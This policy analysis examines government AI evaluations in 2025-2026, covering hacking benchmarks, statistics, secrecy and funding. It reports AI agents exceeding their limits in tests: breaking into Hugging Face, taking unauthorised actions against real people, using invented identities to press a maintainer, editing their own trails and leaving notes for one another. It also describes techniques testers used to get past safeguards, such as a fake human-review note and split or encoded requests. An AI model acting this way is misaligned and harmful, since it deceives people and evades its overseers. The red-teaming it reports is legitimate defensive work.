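The later reports are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. America's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The table gives one hacking result from each of five reports. The results come from different tests, so a lower percentage further down the table does not mean that Chinese models got worse.

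| Chinese model | Report published | Hacking result | Best American result on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 40.0% of Cybench | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40.0% of Cybench | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, estimated from a subset | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 21.4% of ExploitBench | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
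| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack | 28.5 steps (average for the strongest US models) |

### DeepSeek in September 2025

For its first big report on Chinese AI, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

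Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". That was true of the best American models, but less so of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model and the American model most like DeepSeek's. CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking also listed scores for these older models. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, gpt-oss solved 49.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40.0 percent. On a set of real programming problems, DeepSeek solved 54.8 percent and gpt-oss solved 42.6 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, all the leading models scored within a few points of one another.

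The security results were more lopsided. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker diverts an AI agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. For example, if the American agents had followed one malicious instruction in 100, DeepSeek's would have followed 12.

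CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results don't show whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

CAISI also tracks foreign influence and international competition, so some of its findings had little to do with danger. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and one American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's at a similar level of performance.

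### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) concluded in a report published on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were only two months old. The report explains in unusual detail how CAISI made its estimate.

CAISI borrowed the method, item response theory, from research on school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

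p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts each model's ability into a score. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14 (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999, should solve it about 76 percent of the time. The gap of about eight months is the time between the releases of DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, an earlier American model of similar ability.

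The formula gives each model a single ability, but models are better at some subjects than others. DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all but one of the mathematics and science tests, but was 14 points behind on hacking. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so the overall gap is a better measure of competition than of danger. The hacking score alone is more useful to an official worried about cyberattacks, but in this report CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

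Private tests accounted for part of the disagreement with DeepSeek. One is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, although the two were only five points apart on a public programming test. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pattern as DeepSeek, with 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on PortBench, compared with DeepSeek's 74 and 44. DeepSeek's lower score on PortBench therefore does not by itself show that it had trained on the public questions.

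CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

### American hacking scores in a report on a Chinese model

The most informative government figures on American models are in the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For comparison, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their "system-level" safeguards turned off. These safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

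One of the tests was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that has a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. It then has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the model scores points for stages that range from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's code.

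| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are about one point. GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles by five points, but that lead is less certain because the standard errors are almost three points. A government threshold based on puzzles might therefore rank the two models differently from one based on building attacks. Nobody outside government knows which kind of task the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 uses.

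Even these scores may be too low. CAISI did not remove the safeguards that developers had trained into the models, so a model could still refuse some tasks. It also limited each attempt at ExploitBench to 300 messages from the model. An attacker with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and let each attempt run longer.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. Its safeguards seem to have reacted more to malicious wording than to what the user was trying to do. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

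GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the results do not show whether the model gave correct information about making something dangerous or was confidently wrong. A test of uplift would come closer to settling this, but CAISI is still working out how to run such tests. NIST has published draft practices for them and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

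CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, although June press reports, cited in a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), had described an order to stop publishing such findings.

### Checks by the British institute

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as good as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's conclusion. On longer exercises it was closer to Opus 4.5, an older model. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes often work together, so their results are not fully independent, but their agreement makes a simple error in either test less likely.

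UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026. Moonshot already offered the model through its own service but had not yet released the weights, so defenders had a few days' warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model's score on ExploitBench at 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's report earlier that month had given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent, which suggests that small changes in the set-up can matter.) Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, which is to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

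The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models had completed it in six and seven of ten. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

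The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A single success is enough to show this ability. They cautioned that the exercise had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately included. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attack.

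CAISI published an assessment of the next GLM model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), quotes that finding and reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could do so. That interval fits the British estimate of the gap. The analysis also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a competing product and says the same tricks failed against its own models, so its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution than CAISI's report.

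These reports support the Action Plan's argument for testing American models, at least for hacking. By the autumn, anyone could download a model with the hacking abilities that officials had measured in Mythos Preview in the spring.

### Flaws in American products

The tests of American products in 2025 led directly to fixes. OpenAI said its work with CAISI revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. The flaws were in ChatGPT Agent and, according to OpenAI's post on the work, could in some circumstances have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

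The two flaws would have been useless on their own because of OpenAI's security measures. CAISI's testers got around those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Finding this attack took both kinds of expertise. A conventional security tester might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless, and someone who tests only chatbots might not have found them. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, so early access alone evidently did not reveal every serious flaw before launch.

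American and British government testers found that they could get past one of Claude's safety filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also hid harmful requests in codes and split them into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched these weaknesses. The testers then built a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the filters instead of blocking that one method.

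These accounts are convincing because they describe specific flaws and what the companies did about them, and the companies had little reason to invent such embarrassing details. But the accounts are a selected sample, because a company can safely describe flaws it has fixed but not ones it cannot fix. Outsiders therefore know that government testers can find real problems, but not what share of them the companies have solved.

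Testing can also cause problems. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute changed its procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

### What developers disclose about their own models

Developers' statements about government testing vary widely.

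| Model or product | Government access | Change linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's safety filters, 2025 | American and British testers; versions from unprotected to fully protected | Anthropic patched flaws and redesigned the filters |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI; early access, then the released product | OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The US government, before public launch | OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request |
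| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 | The US government; early access | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None mentioned in OpenAI's two safety posts around the launch | OpenAI delayed the model to strengthen safeguards, without citing a government test |

The first two rows describe tests and their results. Google's announcement establishes only that the government had access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Officials may have tested it extensively or hardly at all, and customers who read "early access" as approval would be assuming a result that nobody has published.

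GPT-6 Astra's delay is harder to interpret. It is roughly what one would expect if a secret test had gone badly, but also if OpenAI had followed its own safety policy, which is the explanation the company gives in its posts. Without a statement from the government or OpenAI, the delay is not evidence that a classified test took place.

### Has a classified test changed anything?

In at least one public case, classified testing led to a new safeguard. Anthropic's filter for nuclear conversations grew out of NNSA's red-teaming of Claude. The tests do not appear to have affected the release of a model. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet when the testing began.

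No public case clearly shows a classified test changing a release decision. GPT-5.6 comes closest, because the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release. An alarming result in a classified test could have prompted the request, but officials were already worried about hacking after Mythos and could have asked for a cautious launch before testing anything. In its published explanation, OpenAI mentions the request but no test result behind it.

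A developer could clear up much of this uncertainty without revealing secrets by naming the agency that tested the model, giving the test dates and model version, and saying whether the results led to a change. OpenAI disclosed more than that about ChatGPT Agent, including how often the attack worked.

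## What can these tests fail to show?

Even a fully published result would describe only one version of a model, tested for a limited time with particular tools. Officials have to use that result to judge what the model could do months later for a patient attacker. Better measurement can reduce some of the error in that judgment, but it cannot help with untested models.

### Short tests and weak elicitation

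By July 2026, some outside testers had days to test a new model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared one connection to the developer's service and soon reached its usage limit. An agency that runs its own copy of a model avoids the usage limit but still has a deadline.

Short tests can understate what models can do, because models keep making progress on hard tasks for much longer than most tests allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at UK AISI in which ten models tried 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit up to 999 answers and learned each time whether they had succeeded. All ten were still improving at the limit, so even this generous test did not find their full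 ability.

The effect of raising the token limit varies too much between subjects for evaluators to apply a standard correction. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that already had a large limit, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. Newer models usually scored higher with a lot of computing power, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide more of what this year's model can do.

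A spending limit can change which model looks best. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a hacking benchmark based on real software flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.0 percent of the time with a $5 limit and 19.2 percent with a $10 limit. Opus costs more per token than its rivals, and more than half of its runs ended early because the money ran out. It did worse than other models on a small budget but could do best on a large one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which the quality of elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than the model version did.

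McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability at a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, officials know that the last score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Scores at small budgets also show what a criminal with little money could do. Testers with only 30 days can save time by preparing their tools before the model arrives.

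### Abilities that appear after the test

A model can become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. *CyberGym-E2E* reports that success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points when models retried tasks they had failed, with feedback from the earlier attempt. After release, an outsider or a developer that wants to sell a better product could build a tool that provides such feedback.

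Further training can make a larger difference. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that using the same name for both versions had confused the public debate. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on scores from an early internal version. They were right about that version, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger one.

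The August 2026 framework reduces this problem by calling for versions close to release, but it can't account for tools that nobody has built yet. A safety buffer can help with those. Suppose officials think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 percent, and experience with older models suggests that a year of better tools adds 8 points. They could then act at 52 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's plan to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress made its buffer too small. The assessment gave that part of the plan only 25 percent, partly because the developer did not explain how it would ensure the buffer was wide enough. Retesting after major updates would show whether officials had chosen a sensible buffer.

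### A score close to the threshold

Chance also has a large effect on the results of small tests. The real threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, but suppose it is 60 percent on a certain kind of hacking task. A model attempts 50 tasks and solves 32, or 64 percent. The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 50), or about 6.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 51 to 77 percent.

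The model passed the threshold on this test, but its true success rate could easily be below 60 percent. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model with a true rate of 64 percent would solve fewer than 30 of the 50 tasks almost a quarter of the time, and so would not be designated.

| Tasks, if the model solves 64 percent | Margin | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 51 to 77 percent |
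| 100 | 9 points | 55 to 73 percent |
| 200 | 7 points | 57 to 71 percent |
| 550 | 4 points | 60 to 68 percent |

Narrowing the margin to 4 points takes about 550 tasks, and the bottom of the interval then only just reaches the threshold. The hacking tests with published details are much smaller. UK AISI's set has 71 puzzles, and ExploitBench, which CAISI used on GLM-5.2, covers 41 flaws.

This calculation treats the tasks as independent, which often makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 50 tasks involve five flaws in each of ten programs. A model that understands one program will probably exploit several of its flaws. If the correlation between tasks in the same program is 0.5, the variance triples (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3) and the interval widens to about 41 to 87 percent. The 50 tasks then provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free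 software that adjusts for such clusters.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formula often gives intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In this example the choice of formula makes little difference, since the Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 50 to 76 percent. It matters much more for extreme scores. If a model solved all 50 tasks, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, implying that the model could never fail, while the Wilson interval would put its true success rate at 93 percent or more.

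Testers could also run each task many times, but how much this helps depends on whether officials want to know how well the model does on these 50 tasks or on all similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication on AI statistics, makes this distinction. Enough repeats would show accurately how well the model does on the 50 tasks, but they can't remove the error from sampling only 50, and an attacker will face different ones. NIST recommends considering statistical models that also estimate how hard each question is. These usually give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

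The most efficient way to reduce the uncertainty is probably to choose tasks whose difficulty is near the threshold. Tasks that almost every model solves, or almost none does, provide little information about which side of the threshold a model is on. Officials could also agree in advance on a third verdict, "test further", for any model whose interval includes the threshold. If time runs out, they could treat the model as covered. This might lead to an unnecessary review of up to 30 days, but it would avoid letting a dangerous model skip the review altogether.

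But good tasks are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At the lower price, 550 of them would cost $27.5 million. The NSA may already know of suitable flaws, but it could use them safely only on a system where the developer can't read the questions.

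### Isolation against realism

One AI company told Canal that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. That would be a realistic test, but it would involve other people's computers, and a model that went beyond its task could do harm. A sealed network avoids this danger but lacks much of what a real attacker would use, such as software downloads and people to deceive.

UK AISI found in the summer of 2026 that realistic tests carry risks. It was comparing two imitation networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within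 about an hour.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

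Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included such behaviour, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. An agent also left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, a mistake in the agent's own instructions led it to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, though the institute points out that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

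A sealed network would have prevented all 19 actions, but it would also have hidden the behaviour, since the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive. UK AISI tried a compromise when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole exercise, so nothing Astra did reached the real world. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This method is good for finding out what a model will attempt, but it gives weaker evidence of whether an attack would work, because a simulated computer may respond as if a faulty attack had succeeded.

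Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends considering a lack of observed failures together with any evidence that the model knew it was being tested.

To measure hacking ability, testers need real software on an imitation network. They could copy the tools and public documents a model needs onto that network, or allow connections only to approved sites. UK AISI is adding detailed network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also check that models can solve each task by the intended route.

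Testers also have to verify that the test is isolated. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly isolated test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. Nolan reported that a Meta model broke into another company's service after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Such accidents are less likely on a classified network, but a model there might reach secret files instead, so testers should keep it away from the systems staff use for work.

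### Models and risks outside the review

On 4 August 2026 the White House told developers that its new testing programme would not include open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI. Officials have published no reason for the exclusion. The exclusion spares smaller developers some work, but Nolan reported that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

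Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model from sale. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models. American developers could still submit such models to CAISI's evaluators by separate agreement, and officials could extend the framework to cover them without changing the executive order.

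Foreign developers have little reason to send unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. The best available method for their models is a quick test as soon as they are public, like the one UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3.

A review shortly before release can also come too late for a model that its developer already uses internally. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face case supports this. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A 30-day review before release might not have started by then.

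Hobbhahn and some other evaluators therefore want outside tests during training. An agency could ask for one before a developer first lets a new model act on its internal systems, and another before release. Early versions are weaker and change quickly, so these tests would need repeating. Between tests, the developer can monitor the model continuously. OpenAI wrote in August that it was doing this for Astra, using monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt dangerous activity. But outsiders have to trust the company to act on those alerts.

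The review also leaves out dangers other than cyber risks. Executive Order 14409 calls only for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons does not count towards the threshold. Under the current rules, the best remedy is to test for those risks under the centre's agreements with developers. It would be more dependable to give each field its own threshold, set by the agency with expertise in it.

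### Money and staff

Most of these remedies require more tests and more skilled people. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff.

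The comparison makes the American effort look smaller than it is. NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories have their own budgets and most of the classified expertise. But CAISSI handles the agreements with developers and much of the unclassified testing, so a shortage of staff there can delay everyone else. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and dismissed one within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running the centre as well.

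Computing costs alone could take up a large part of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget. Suppose the centre gave a model 550 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, the test would use 137.5 billion tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, it would cost $275,000, and ten such tests would take more than a quarter of the budget. Many attempts would finish early, but this estimate excludes salaries and the cost of writing the tasks.

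Developers could pay for the computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do for government tests of some of its models, but the centre would still need its own experts to decide what to test and to notice when a result looks wrong. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards for frontier AI evaluations. Several of these research centres have scientists with security clearances, so they could also lend staff for a difficult test. More money for CAISSI would still be the simplest remedy. Matching the British budget would take about $70 million more a year, which is less than the price of three sets of 550 unpublished software flaws.

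## Who can check the evaluators when results are secret?

A bigger budget would let CAISSI run better tests, but people outside government could confirm the improvement only by reading the methods and results. In 2026 officials withheld much of that material, including rules that one official had described as unclassified.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article. The instruction came amid fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's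 sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd called NSA's cyber expertise critical and did not object to its new role. He argued that outside researchers build on open findings, and that businesses can use CAISI's work on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe Chinese models. The same reasoning applies to American models, which those businesses also buy.

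It is unclear how far CAISI followed the reported instruction. It still released its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all open-weight models from Chinese companies, afterwards. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint. He said CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

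The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's last known report was then about seven weeks old, but that gap proves little, because about five months had passed between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence for a halt is the reported instruction, whose text nobody has released. Officials may be approving reports one at a time, which would explain why the published ones were about foreign models, but this is a guess.

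### A framework that companies have read

The executive order requires officials to classify the cyber benchmark. It does not require them to classify or publish the August framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out. On 3 August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" such things to everyone, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Axios also could not establish whether any allied governments might qualify as trusted partners.

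Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to release the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

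Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after its requests of 7 August had produced no records. The defendants are the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The group claims that the agencies violated the Freedom of Information Act by failing to speed up its requests and by failing to hand over the records. It wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It does not ask the court to stop the reviews or seek the secret benchmark or threshold.

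The science office responded in mid-September with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the redactions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply.

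| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged advice |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

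Even without the documents, the index adds to what the public knows. The messages name partners the government had cleared to use "a covered model" before release. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules, and they were still doing so in mid-September. The government also said the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received. It seems that developers propose customers and officials decide which ones get the model early.

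The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, so it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. The standing rules on secrecy allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who read it that day should have needed clearances.

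The claim of privilege also has a weakness, because it mainly protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The government can also invoke a separate privilege for presidential communications. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that argument for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which officials had already circulated widely, and ordered its release. The judge in the present case could treat a document about hacking differently from one about aid. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

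Even a requester who wins might get the records too late to use them. Protect Democracy argues that developers release new models every few weeks or months, each perhaps under rules that have changed since the last. Freedom of Information Act requests take much longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, long enough for five consecutive 30-day reviews.

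### Commerce, the spy agencies and the White House

Officials had been arguing for months about who should do the testing. In May, The Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that people could use for hacking. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

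The June order settled the argument largely in favour of the security agencies, since NSA's director decides which models are covered. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal counted the order as a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent seems to have influence over AI testing even though he does not directly oversee it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he was Amazon's point of contact when the company had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

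CAISI's rapid turnover of directors left it poorly placed to defend its position. The Trump administration dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, less than two weeks before the framework was due (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

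In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

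Because the new arrangement is informal, it would make a change to a report harder to detect. If the Commerce Secretary orders a change, there is usually a document that an investigator can find, but a phone call from the White House to an acting director may leave no trace. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding.

### The case for secrecy

In its October reply, the government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The argument is most convincing for the messages about trusted partners. Each partner has early access to a model with exceptional hacking abilities, so a foreign intelligence service could use a list of partners to choose which banks, utilities or software companies to break into and whose employees to bribe. The partners would also have reason not to take part if doing so made them targets.

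Test results on an unreleased model deserve similar protection, at least until its release. Confidentiality also helps the government get access to models. No law requires developers to give the government versions of their models without safeguards, and a company that expects an embarrassing report may send a weaker version or none.

It was also sensible to pause in June and agree on who could publish what. If CAISI reported that a model had done poorly on public hacking puzzles while NSA's secret benchmark showed it to be dangerous, NSA would have to either leave a misleading report uncorrected or reveal something about its own result.

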